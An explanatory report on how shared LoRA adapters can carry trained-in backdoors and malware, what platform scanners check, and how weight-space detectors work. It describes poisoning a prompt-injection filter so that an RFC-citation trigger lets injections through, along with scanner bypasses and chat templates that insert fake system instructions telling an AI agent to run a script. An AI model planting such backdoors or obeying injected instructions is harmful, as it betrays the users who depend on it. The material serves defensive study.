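# Screening community-shared adapters for backdoors: what hosting platforms and individual users can check

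## What is a shared adapter, and how can it hide a backdoor?

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model, called the base model, behaves. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a network learns in training. The base model is a complete language or image model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or the image generator FLUX, whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Someone who wants it to sort customer emails or draw a particular character can train only the adapter, without changing the base model's weights. This takes far less memory than training the whole model, and a home graphics card is often enough. An adapter file may be only a few megabytes. People publish adapters on Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, and on Civitai, a site for image models.

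A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An adapter with a backdoor does its advertised job well, so people download it and keep using it.

### LoRA and the weight update

Almost every shared adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) found that 98.4% of the 20,834 model cards (description pages on the company's site) that mention exactly one adapter method mention LoRA. It also found 7,111 LoRAs and 374 adapters of other kinds in a sample of 10,000 files from an outside image site.

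A network consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, W₀, with d rows and k columns: it turns an input x of k numbers into an output of d numbers. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. Their product is the weight update,

ΔW = BA,

which has the same shape as W₀. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, write the adapted layer as y = W₀x + BAx. The inner width r is the rank, and it sets the adapter's size and capacity. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor, which one can think of as part of B.

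For example, let d and k be 3 and r be 1, with B the column (1, 0, 2) and A the row (0.5, 0, −1). Then ΔW has the rows (0.5, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −2). The file stores six numbers instead of nine, which saves little space, but for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16 it stores 131,072 instead of 16.8 million.

For the input x = (2, 1, 0), Ax is 1, so the adapter adds (1, 0, 2) to the layer's output. For x = (2, 1, 1), Ax is 0, so the adapter adds nothing. A determines when the update acts, and B determines what it adds. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) use the same simplified picture in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a UK AI Security Institute study of how to recognise adapters made for child abuse imagery. In their version, a cue direction in the input switches on a fixed direction in the output. Real adapters have higher ranks and spread over dozens of layers,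 so they are rarely this simple. But the picture shows why a backdoor fits so easily into a LoRA. These matrices already respond to some inputs and not others, and the arithmetic is the same whether the cue is a request for legal prose or an attacker's secret phrase.

A user can keep the adapter separate or merge it by permanently adding ΔW to W₀. After merging, the user can examine the adapter on its own only if they kept the original file.

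### What a download contains

An adapter on Hugging Face needs two files to load, one containing the weights and a small text file called adapter_config.json. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loading software reads the base model's name from this configuration file, fetches that model and applies the adapter to it. The configuration file also records the adapter's rank, its scaling factor and the layers it modifies.

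These settings vary. Africa and colleagues collected 63,288 image LoRAs from one large platform. Of those whose rank they could read, 47.4% had rank 16, 17.5% had rank 4 and 14.8% had rank 32. About two thirds of the adapters modified both the attention layers, which relate parts of the input to one another, and the feed-forward or projection layers around them. The rest modified only one of these kinds or included convolution layers.

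A weights file can also include notes on how its maker trained the adapter, but these are patchy, and the uploader can edit or delete them. In the same collection, 21% of the adapters had detailed training records. Another 45% came from software that records little more than the base model, a step count and one trigger word. Trigger words are an ordinary, openly advertised feature of image LoRAs, and 12.4% of the adapters with detailed records used a rare or made-up one. Users type the word to call up the character or style, so its presence does not mark a backdoor.

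Even the base model named in an adapter's configuration file can be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) tested 80 adapters from Hugging Face's search results, each on the base model the researchers had specified, and six worked. The main cause of failure was that the adapter belonged to a different base model, which was true of 66% of those that loaded. Many of these would work on the right model, so the figure measures how easily a user can choose a mismatched adapter, not how many adapters are broken. Some adapters do not work even on the model they claim to fit. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) gathered LoRAs for one version of Meta's Llama and discarded a few whose matrices had the wrong shape for it or whose weights included invalid numbers. Any check that runs an adapter therefore has to start by establishing which base model it belongs to.

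### Malicious code and learned backdoors

A downloaded adapter can do harm in two quite separate ways. One is ordinary malware, and here the file format matters.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and for years most AI weights were shared as pickle files. A pickle file contains instructions that rebuild the saved objects and can call arbitrary functions. Opening a malicious pickle file with an unrestricted loader can therefore run the attacker's program on the user's machine. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most common library for training neural networks, permit only a short list of harmless operations by default, but some people still use older versions or unsafe settings.

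Hugging Face developed Safetensors as the replacement. A Safetensors file holds only a text header and raw numbers, so loading it runs no code from the file. GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp and many programs for running models at home, also holds numbers and descriptive fields and runs no program on loading. However, an attacker can still exploit a bug in the software that reads the file. A GGUF file may also include a chat template, a small script that arranges the conversation before the model reads it, and software that runs such templates without restrictions has exposed its users to attack.

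The other danger is in the weights themselves. A backdoored adapter can be a valid safetensors file that contains no executable code. A file scan, which searches for malicious code or known malware, is the wrong tool for finding the backdoor because it does not examine the behavior trained into the weights. The trigger also may not be a fixed string that someone could search for. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers that include single words, long text templates, themes and a switch from one language to another.

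Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built such an adapter and measured how little it took to plant the backdoor. The adapter's advertised job was to catch prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI application reads. It labels each piece of text INJECTION or BENIGN. Lelle trained it at rank 16 on top of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, using a public set of 546 labelled prompts. To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injection examples and put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy. (RFCs are the numbered documents that set internet standards.) Lelle then changed the copies' labels to BENIGN and added them to the training data, leaving the original examples unchanged.

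The test set had 116 prompts, 60 of them injections. Attack success rate here means the share of those 60 that the adapter failed to catch when they began with the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Accuracy without the trigger | Injections caught without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 91.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 90.0% | 100% |

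With 25 poisoned examples, the filter accepted every injection that contained the phrase. Lelle gives this as 4.2% of the training set, though 25 out of 571 is closer to 4.4%. Without the phrase, the poisoned adapter scored exactly the same as the clean one. A developer testing it on the standard test data would have had no reason to suspect anything, and anyone who knew the phrase could have got any attack past it.

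The backdoor emerged quickly but unevenly between 10 and 25 poisoned examples. Lelle trained three adapters at each count from 15 to 24, and the average attack success rate rose from 31% to 94%. In the middle of that range, success varied widely depending on which examples were used. The finished backdoor also responded to more than the phrase used to train it. In the adapter with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs with a section number triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards, such as ISO or NIST documents, triggered it 17% of the time. The adapter had learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number.

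This is a two-label task on a small model, and the number of examples an attack needs depends on the set-up. At rank 8, 25 examples gave an average attack success rate of only 52.8%. A longer trigger made of common English words averaged 79% with 25 examples. On a version of Qwen more than four times larger, 15 examples were enough for the full effect. When Lelle varied the rank and the trigger, accuracy without the trigger stayed between 94% and 97%.

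### How many adapters people share

Sun and colleagues put the number of adapters on Hugging Face at just over 10,000 in January 2024. By February 2026, *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* referred to "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs", with a link to the site's own filter for them. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025, and its live listing in 2026 showed 2,976,664, but these totals cover models of every kind and don't state how many are adapters. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so a large share of what a platform would have to check has few users.

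Civitai's figures are older and harder to compare. In a yearly review that includes its 2024 revenue, Civitai counted 320,300 published resources, a category wider than LoRAs, and 445,600 LoRAs trained with the site's own tools. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a much higher rate, 868,069 LoRAs a month, from a case study by Runpod. Runpod is a vendor that rents out computing power, and many adapters trained on the site never become public. A reasonable estimate is hundreds of thousands of shared adapters on each of the two sites, and anything more exact would be guesswork.

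Other sites also host adapters, and files move between them. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied 23,947 image models, including adapters, that were openly advertised by their makers for uses that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. They found these models on eight sites. About 41% had copies on more than one site, and 12% were still available through an archive site after the original host had banned them. The study wasn't about backdoors, but a backdoored adapter could spread in the same way, so removing it from one platform may not take it out of circulation.

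### What a platform and a single user each have

A hosting platform has every upload, so it can compare one adapter with thousands of others for the same base model. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026), a note on changes to the site, mentions a filter that already lists every adapter there. The platform also has servers to run checks on and records of each account's age, other uploads and any complaints against it.

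An individual user usually has one adapter file and one machine. *Customization under Fire* describes people choosing image LoRAs by their preview pictures, titles and ratings, none of which show how the adapter behaves when a trigger appears. But the user is in the position of the defender Lelle describes, who has the weights of both the adapter and the base model, knows what job the adapter is supposed to do, and can try any input on it. A careful user might also train a clean adapter for the same job as a comparison.

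Neither of them has the training data or the trigger. If they had the data, they could easily spot 25 examples that all begin with the same odd phrase and carry the wrong label, and if they had the trigger, they could confirm the backdoor with one test. Sun and colleagues assume a detector has even less information, with access only to the weights and no knowledge of the training settings or even the adapter's task.

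### How to score a detector

A checker who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on indirect evidence. Most detectors turn that evidence into a score for each adapter, some using the weights and others the outputs. A detector flags any adapter that scores above its threshold. Recall is the share of backdoored adapters it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean adapters it flags.

Suppose ten adapters have scores from 0 to 9. The five backdoored ones score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and the five clean ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

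| Flag scores above | Backdoored adapters flagged | Recall | Clean adapters flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors and raises more false alarms. The AUC summarizes the ranking without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. The ten adapters make 25 pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter. The backdoored adapter scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/25, or 0.84. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5.

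Somebody has to set a detector's threshold using a reference set of adapters already known to be clean or backdoored, and the size of that set limits what the result can show. With five clean adapters, the false positive rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. Lelle set thresholds for one detector so that it flagged none of four clean adapters, but warns that this result describes only those four, not clean adapters in general. Recall and the false positive rate also don't account for the base rate, the share of all adapters on a site that are backdoored. The base rate is half in the toy example but unknown on a real site. If it is very low, most of the adapters a detector flags could be clean even when its false positive rate looks small.

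## What do hosting platforms scan for today?

Hugging Face, Civitai and Microsoft all scan model files for malicious code. None of them documents a test for a backdoor that an adapter learned in training. Some of their scanners report "backdoors", but the word usually refers to hidden code, so a clean result can seem to rule out learned backdoors when it doesn't.

### Hugging Face's scanners

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file in a repository for malware after each commit (a recorded change to the repository's files). The scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and can take a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, ClamAV catches many dangerous files but not attacks through pickle, so a second scan lists the functions that pickle files would import.

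Three outside companies add their own scan results to Hugging Face's. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks the files in public repositories for dangerous pickles and similar exploits in other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. The partnership began in October 2024. JFrog (2025), a software security company, announced in March 2025 that it would scan every model on the site. VirusTotal (2025), a Google service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines, followed in October 2025.

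Visitors see the results in the repository's file list.

| What a visitor sees | What it means |
|---|---|
| "ok" beside a file | The scan finished and found nothing |
| "Infected" or "Unsafe" beside a file | A scanner flagged the file |
| No badge | The file is waiting, the scan is still running, or the scan failed |
| "Detected Pickle imports" | Loading the file would import the listed functions; Hugging Face highlights suspicious ones |
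| A warning on the whole repository | At least one file has an unsafe result |

The page for *malicious-models-repo*, a public repository of dangerous sample files, has a warning about six unsafe files. It lists a single import for one tiny pickle file, "posix.system", a function that runs operating-system commands and that a model has no obvious need for.

Hugging Face's warning that a file is unsafe does not stop anyone from downloading it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a LoRA repository with two malicious pickle files. Loading them with PyTorch ran shell commands, read sensitive files and opened connections to an outside server. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026, but it was still public.

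### How a pickle scanner reads a file

The loader carries out a pickle file's instructions in order. It keeps its working materials on a stack, a pile where each step adds or removes items at the top. Three steps are enough for an attack:

1. A GLOBAL instruction fetches a function by name from Python's libraries and puts it on the stack.
2. Another instruction puts an argument, such as a piece of text, on top of it.
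3. A REDUCE instruction takes both off the stack, calls the function with that argument and puts the result back.

Hugging Face's example uses Python's exec function, which runs any text as code, to run a harmless command that prints a message. An attacker could replace that command with one that steals passwords.

Even an ordinary PyTorch pickle has to call a function that rebuilds each matrix from the stored numbers, so a scanner that flagged every function call would flag nearly every file. Picklescan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, instead reads the file's instructions without running them and checks the name of each function the file would import against a blocklist of dangerous ones. It would flag exec but not PyTorch's rebuilding function.

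Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof". The blocklist only covers functions that somebody has thought to add. The scanner must also read the file exactly as PyTorch does, or it may check something different from what the user loads.

### Malicious files that passed

Both weaknesses caused failures in 2025. Researchers at the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that connected to a fixed internet address. According to the German technology site heise, a screenshot of the scan results for one of them showed that Protect AI and ClamAV had found nothing wrong, and that picklescan apparently had not recognised the file as a pickle.

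CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* gives two reasons why picklescan missed malicious models on Hugging Face. The files used an unusual compression format, which probably kept them from being recognized. They were also broken, and picklescan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python's loader doesn't check this first. It runs each instruction as it reads it, so code near the start of the file runs before the loader reaches the damaged part. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than a live attack. It told Hugging Face on 20 January, the company quickly removed the models, and changes to picklescan improved its handling of broken files.

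ReversingLabs also cites work by another security company, Checkmarx, which found functions that could run code but were missing from the blocklist.

JFrog then found three more ways to bypass Picklescan, described in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). The tool could misidentify a file's type, fail to scan a damaged archive that PyTorch would still open, and rate some functions closely related to blocked ones as only suspicious. JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and the maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September.

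The alternative to a blocklist is an allowlist, which rejects any import that nobody has approved. Hugging Face proposed one on its own page. The security company Trail of Bits later built such a scanner, and its *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the scanner caught every malicious file in the company's test and passed 99% of the safe ones. JFrog objects that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the check off. JFrog counts more than 200,000 PyTorch models on Hugging Face, so a 1% false-alarm rate there would put warnings on about 2,000 safe ones.

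### False alarms in code scanning

False alarms were already a problem. JFrog examined the models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe on Hugging Face and concluded that more than 96% were harmless. This is the share of warnings that were wrong, not the false positive rate. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but the cause it describes is believable. Many warnings came from getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but ordinary image-recognition models also use it routinely.

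JFrog saw the same pattern in TensorFlow, another library for training networks. A TensorFlow model can contain a Lambda layer, which holds arbitrary Python code, and scanners marked any model with one as suspicious. They flagged more than 28,000 models, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog argues that users learn to ignore a warning they see so often.

The companies disagree about how to treat the code they find. According to Hugging Face, JFrog's scanner extracts the code and analyzes whether it is harmful, which is meant to reduce false positives. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, even if the code looks harmless, because attackers can disguise it. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to its report *4M Models Scanned* (2025). If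 each model is one repository, that is about 3.7% of them. The count includes a lot of harmless code, so it is not an estimate of how many models are malicious.

With both approaches, an analyst can at least settle a doubtful case by extracting the code and reading what it does, but a suspicious adapter has only matrices of numbers to examine.

### Malspark's search of the whole site

A search of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious models from two accounts. Antivirus and pickle scanners had not flagged the malicious files. Düzgün (2026) reported the results for Malspark, a security project, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day, but the number of users affected may be lower because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

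Düzgün's published method covers two hiding places, the chat template and the end of a GGUF file. The search parsed 572,184 templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A GGUF file's header lists where each matrix begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those stretches, so an attacker can add a whole program after the last matrix without changing how the model works. The search included 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

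The account Mir2k uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden at the end of each file. The chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into a terminal would unpack and start the hidden program. Anyone who downloaded the files before that date has the program but not the instruction that leads a user to launch it.

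The other account, timdedid, published three models whose templates checked the user's message for a phrase such as "What is". When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Like a learned backdoor, this has a trigger and a hidden response, but the trigger is ordinary text that anyone who opens the template can read.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, and Faisal reports a later total of 2,807 downloads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one surviving copy, with 173 downloads, on Ollama, a service for downloading and running models at home. KIberblick identified it without downloading the model, by comparing its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, with that of the malicious file. The same method would find exact copies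 of a known backdoored adapter on other sites, but it would miss a copy in which someone had changed a single number.

The search did not test for learned backdoors, so its result of five models in 3.27 million does not show how common learned backdoors are. Düzgün also released a free tool, gguf-radar, that rebuilds a file without the hidden data but leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in the weights would remain.

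### Civitai and Arc en Ciel

Civitai runs a virus scan and a pickle scan on uploads. Its developer page *Model versions* lists both results in each file's record. Another developer page, *ModelClamScan*, identifies the virus scanner as ClamAV, which Hugging Face also uses. Each result can be Pending, Success, Danger or Error, according to pub.dev's *CivitaFile class*, the documentation of an independent program that reads Civitai's data.

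The example in Civitai's documentation is a 6.8-gigabyte safetensors file with "Success" for both scans. Safetensors files contain no pickle instructions, so passing the pickle scan adds nothing to the format's own guarantee. Civitai also has a tool that extracts the descriptive header from a safetensors file. None of these pages describes running an adapter to see how it behaves.

Arc en Ciel, a smaller site for image models, is stricter about what people can download. Its *Model Safety & Download Verification*, updated in October 2026, lists 16,064 downloadable versions, 15,976 of them in safetensors format. The site blocks every file whose status is not CLEAN, including files still waiting for a scan, and currently delivers no pickle files. This avoids the problem Ali found on Hugging Face, where a flagged file stayed available. But "CLEAN" means that the file is well formed and has passed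 the site's scans, and an adapter with a learned backdoor can meet both conditions.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft hosts models for business customers in a catalogue called Foundry, and scans only part of it. In a post about Foundry's security, Microsoft lists four checks for its "highest-visibility models":

- a search for malicious code embedded in the model
- a search for known and newly discovered software vulnerabilities
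- "backdoor detection"
- an integrity check of the model's layers and matrices for tampering or corruption

A model's description page shows whether Microsoft has scanned the model. For DeepSeek R1, an especially prominent model, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and attack the system. Microsoft warns that no scan can detect every malicious action and tells customers to base their trust mainly on the model's provider.

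Hiep Dang, of the security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote a 2024 post for Microsoft stating that HiddenLayer's scans did not then cover customers' fine-tuned models or models imported directly from Hugging Face. That may have changed, but in February 2026 Microsoft still described its malware scanning as a service for high-visibility models, which community adapters generally are not.

Microsoft does not explain how its integrity check on the matrices works, but it probably would not detect a learned backdoor. Tampering checks usually compare a file with a trusted original. A newly trained adapter has no such original, so a backdoor planted by its maker would not show up as a change.

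### What the scanners mean by "backdoor"

In computer security, a backdoor is usually a hidden way into someone's machine. JFrog uses the word in this sense when it warns that a malicious pickle can steal data or install backdoors. Microsoft's "backdoor detection" also concerns code, and its post gives arbitrary code execution and network calls as examples.

Protect AI and JFrog also look for "architectural backdoors". Some file formats, such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store the network's sequence of calculations along with its weights. An attacker can add a branch to that sequence that checks the input for a pattern and changes the answer when it finds one. To the user, this looks the same as a learned backdoor, but a scanner can look for the extra branch because it is a separate part of the file. A LoRA in safetensors format has no place for such a branch because it stores only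 matrices and labels, and the software that loads it supplies the calculation, W₀x + BAx.

Scan reports are easy to misread. Protect AI's reports now appear on a Palo Alto Networks site and group findings under deserialization threats (code that runs when the file loads), backdoor threats and runtime threats. In a 2024 report on a set of test models, four checks came back unsafe and the backdoor heading was empty. A reader could take the empty heading to mean that the company had tested the model for hidden behaviour and found none.

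Some of the companies describe backdoors that a model learns in training. JFrog warns of models that return fixed outputs for particular trigger inputs, and VirusTotal names data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the risks to AI models. However, JFrog's list of the attacks its scanner tries to detect covers embedded code and architectural backdoors, and the tools VirusTotal describes analyse files and code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) most clearly distinguishes malware in a model file, which the company's Foundry scans look for, from a "model backdoor" trained into the weights. Microsoft researchers have built a scanner for learned backdoors, but the post does not present it as a check on Foundry's catalogue.

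Hugging Face's documentation has pages on malware scanning, pickle scanning, scanning for leaked passwords and keys, and the Protect AI and JFrog scanners, but none on testing what a model has learned. The platform could run such tests without disclosing them, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, but users have no published results to rely on.

### What a "safe" badge means for a safetensors adapter

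If an adapter in safetensors format has an "ok" badge from every scanner on Hugging Face, then ClamAV and the other scanners found no malware they recognise in the file. The format already rules out most of that danger. The loading software also rejects a safetensors file with extra data at the end, so Mir2k's trick of appending a program would not work.

The badge on the weights file does not cover the repository's other files, which can still cause harm. In May 2026 HiddenLayer found a repository posing as an OpenAI release that had reached more than 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the malware was in a Python script that users were supposed to run. An adapter's repository can also include a chat template in a separate file, and Düzgün notes that hidden instructions work there just as they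 do in GGUF. A downloader therefore has to check the scan results for every file in the current version, since Mir2k changed its templates days after the first upload.

The badge doesn't help detect learned backdoors. Poisoning Lelle's prompt-injection filter changed the values in its matrices but left their names and shapes the same as in the clean version. If Lelle uploaded both adapters as safetensors files, the scans described here should give both the same result. If a user thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that an adapter had a learned backdoor, seeing the badge shouldn't change that estimate.

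## How can a backdoor be looked for in the weights alone?

A weight check is a calculation on the numbers in an adapter file. It doesn't run the model, so the checker doesn't need test prompts or a guess at the trigger. It can only work if poisoned training examples change the matrices in a way that ordinary training does not.

There is some reason to expect a backdoor to leave a mark on the weights, because it is a simple rule that has to override whatever the model would otherwise do. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, argue that such a rule dominates the weight update. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model. When they plotted the updates at each layer using t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data as points on a page, the clean and backdoored adapters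 fell into partly separate groups.

Most weight checks examine the attention layers. Each layer has four weight matrices (the query, key, value and output projections), and an adapter can hold a separate update for each.

### PEFTGuard: a classifier that reads whole updates

Sun and colleagues' detector, PEFTGuard, feeds the updates themselves to a neural network. At every layer, it multiplies B by A for the query projection and again for the value projection. The products have the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, so one classifier can process adapters of rank 8 and rank 2,048. PEFTGuard then stacks the products from all layers. For Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, the stack holds 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.

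The classifier starts with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the matrices and condenses them. Ordinary network layers then use the result to label the adapter clean or backdoored. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with a layer that averages blocks of numbers, accuracy in one test fell from 98% to 50%, no better than guessing. With a layer that kept only the largest number in each block, accuracy was 89%.

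PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters, was built to train and test the classifier. Its groups total 5,900 clean adapters and 7,400 backdoored ones, and most groups contain 250 of each. About 70% of the adapters are for Llama-2-7B, and the rest are for eight other models, two of which process images. The usual rank is 256, much higher than the ranks of 4 to 32 common among shared image adapters.

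The backdoored adapters learned from data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned. The language-model groups use six kinds of trigger:

| Attack or dataset | Trigger |
|---|---|
| RIPPLES | A rare word such as "cf", inserted at random |
| InsertSent | A fixed sentence, such as one about watching a 3D movie with friends |
| Syntactic | A particular sentence structure |
| StyleBkd | Text rewritten in a biblical style |
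| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | The odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp" |
| toxic-backdoors-hard | A sentence that mentions Manchester United |

The first four attacks make the adapter give a fixed wrong answer, such as filing any news story under "World". The last two make it write toxic text.

Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of each group and tested it on the other 20%, usually 100 adapters. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, its average accuracy was between 98.3% and 100%, and its AUC was never below 0.984. Earlier detectors did much worse. MNTD, for example, classifies a model by its internal responses to specially trained queries. It reached 88% accuracy on a RoBERTa sentiment task but 51% on text generation, where PEFTGuard made no mistakes.

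PEFTGuard also detected backdoors that hardly worked. One group of adapters used AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The backdoors in this group had an attack success rate of only 11%, yet PEFTGuard classified every adapter in the test correctly. The classifier therefore seems to detect that an adapter was trained on poisoned data, whether or not the backdoor works. A cautious platform might want that, but it is unclear which feature of the poisoned data the classifier responds to, and it may not be the backdoor itself.

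### Singular values

PEFTGuard's stack for a single Llama-2-7B adapter takes up about 4 gigabytes, although the adapter's thin matrices generate all of it. The other three checks first reduce each update to a few summary numbers. Most of these come from its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its separate directions. One can write any LoRA update as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

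Each term works like the rank-1 adapter in the first section, with v as the input direction, u as the output direction and the singular value σ as the strength of the response. The v directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and a LoRA of rank r has at most r of them. If a backdoor adds one strong rule to an otherwise varied update, σ₁ should be noticeably larger than the other singular values.

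Computing singular values directly from a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is slow, and a large site would have to do it many times for every adapter. Puertolas Merenciano's group avoids this by using the QR decomposition, as do Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) in *Z-PEFT*. The decomposition splits a tall thin matrix into two factors, Q and R. The columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and R is a small square matrix with zeros below its diagonal.

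1. Split B, which has d rows and r columns, into Q_B R_B. The factor R_B is only r by r.
2. Turn A on its side and split it in the same way: Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. It follows that A = R_Aᵀ Q_Aᵀ.
3. Substitute both into the update: ΔW = BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ. Call the r-by-r matrix in the middle M.
4. Find the singular values of M by writing it as M = UΣVᵀ.
5. Substitute again: ΔW = (Q_B U) Σ (Q_A V)ᵀ.

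Multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles, so Q_B U and Q_A V each still have columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. The last line is therefore a singular value decomposition of ΔW, and Σ contains all the singular values of ΔW except for extra zeros. At rank 16, M has 256 entries, while ΔW has 16.8 million.

### A worked example

A rank-2 adapter for a matrix with four rows and three columns could have a matrix B with rows (1, 5), (1, 1), (1, 5) and (1, 1), and a matrix A with rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

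The first column of B is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2, so the first column of Q_B is (½, ½, ½, ½). The second column of B is (5, 1, 5, 1). Its overlap with the first column of Q_B is 6, and removing that overlap leaves (2, −2, 2, −2), which has length 4. R_B therefore has the rows (2, 6) and (0, 4). The rows of A are at right angles, with lengths 2 and 1, so R_A has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying R_B by R_Aᵀ gives M the rows (4, 6) and (0, 4).

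For a 2-by-2 matrix, the product of the singular values is the size of the determinant, here 4 × 4 = 16. The sum of their squares is the sum of the squared entries, here 16 + 36 + 16 = 68. The singular values are therefore 8 and 2. Multiplying out BA and computing its singular values directly gives the same answer.

The table compares this update with a balanced one whose singular values are 5 and 5.

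| Statistic | How to compute it | Values 8 and 2 | Values 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (total size) | Square root of the sum of squares | 8.25 | 7.07 |
| Concentration | Largest value divided by the sum | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p, where p is each value's share of the sum | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | e raised to the entropy | 1.65 | 2.00 |

High concentration and low entropy both mean that one direction accounts for most of the adapter's change to the weights. Doubling every entry of B would double the Frobenius norm but leave the other three statistics unchanged. A checker who relies on norms therefore has to include the adapter's scaling factor. Otherwise, two files that change the model equally could get different scores.

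### Five statistics for each attention matrix

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examine only layer 21. For each of its four attention projections, they compute five statistics: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis. Kurtosis rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. This gives 20 numbers per adapter.

For each base model, the method calibrates on 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. The clean adapters were trained on public datasets of instructions, school mathematics, coding and question answering. Half of the backdoored adapters react to a rare word and half to a particular phrase or context, and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data was poisoned. The method rescales each of the 20 statistics by its mean and spread in the reference set, then fits a logistic regression that converts a weighted sum of them into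 a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers set the threshold using a fifth of the calibration adapters, which they hold back from the fitting. If every backdoored adapter in that group scores higher than every clean one, they put the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between the two sets of scores. For example, if the highest clean score is 0.2 and the lowest backdoored score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.35. If the scores overlap, they choose the threshold that maximizes recall minus the false positive rate.

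The check perfectly separated 50 new clean adapters from 50 new backdoored ones for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. But 50 clean adapters are too few to measure a low false positive rate. A check that wrongly flagged 5% of clean adapters would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the 50.

An earlier version of the method added the four projection updates together before computing the statistics, which left five numbers per adapter. On Llama-3.2-3B, it correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones. Kurtosis and concentration made up about 80% of the weight in its score. Keeping the projections separate makes sense because the researchers later found that the most informative statistic differs between base models.

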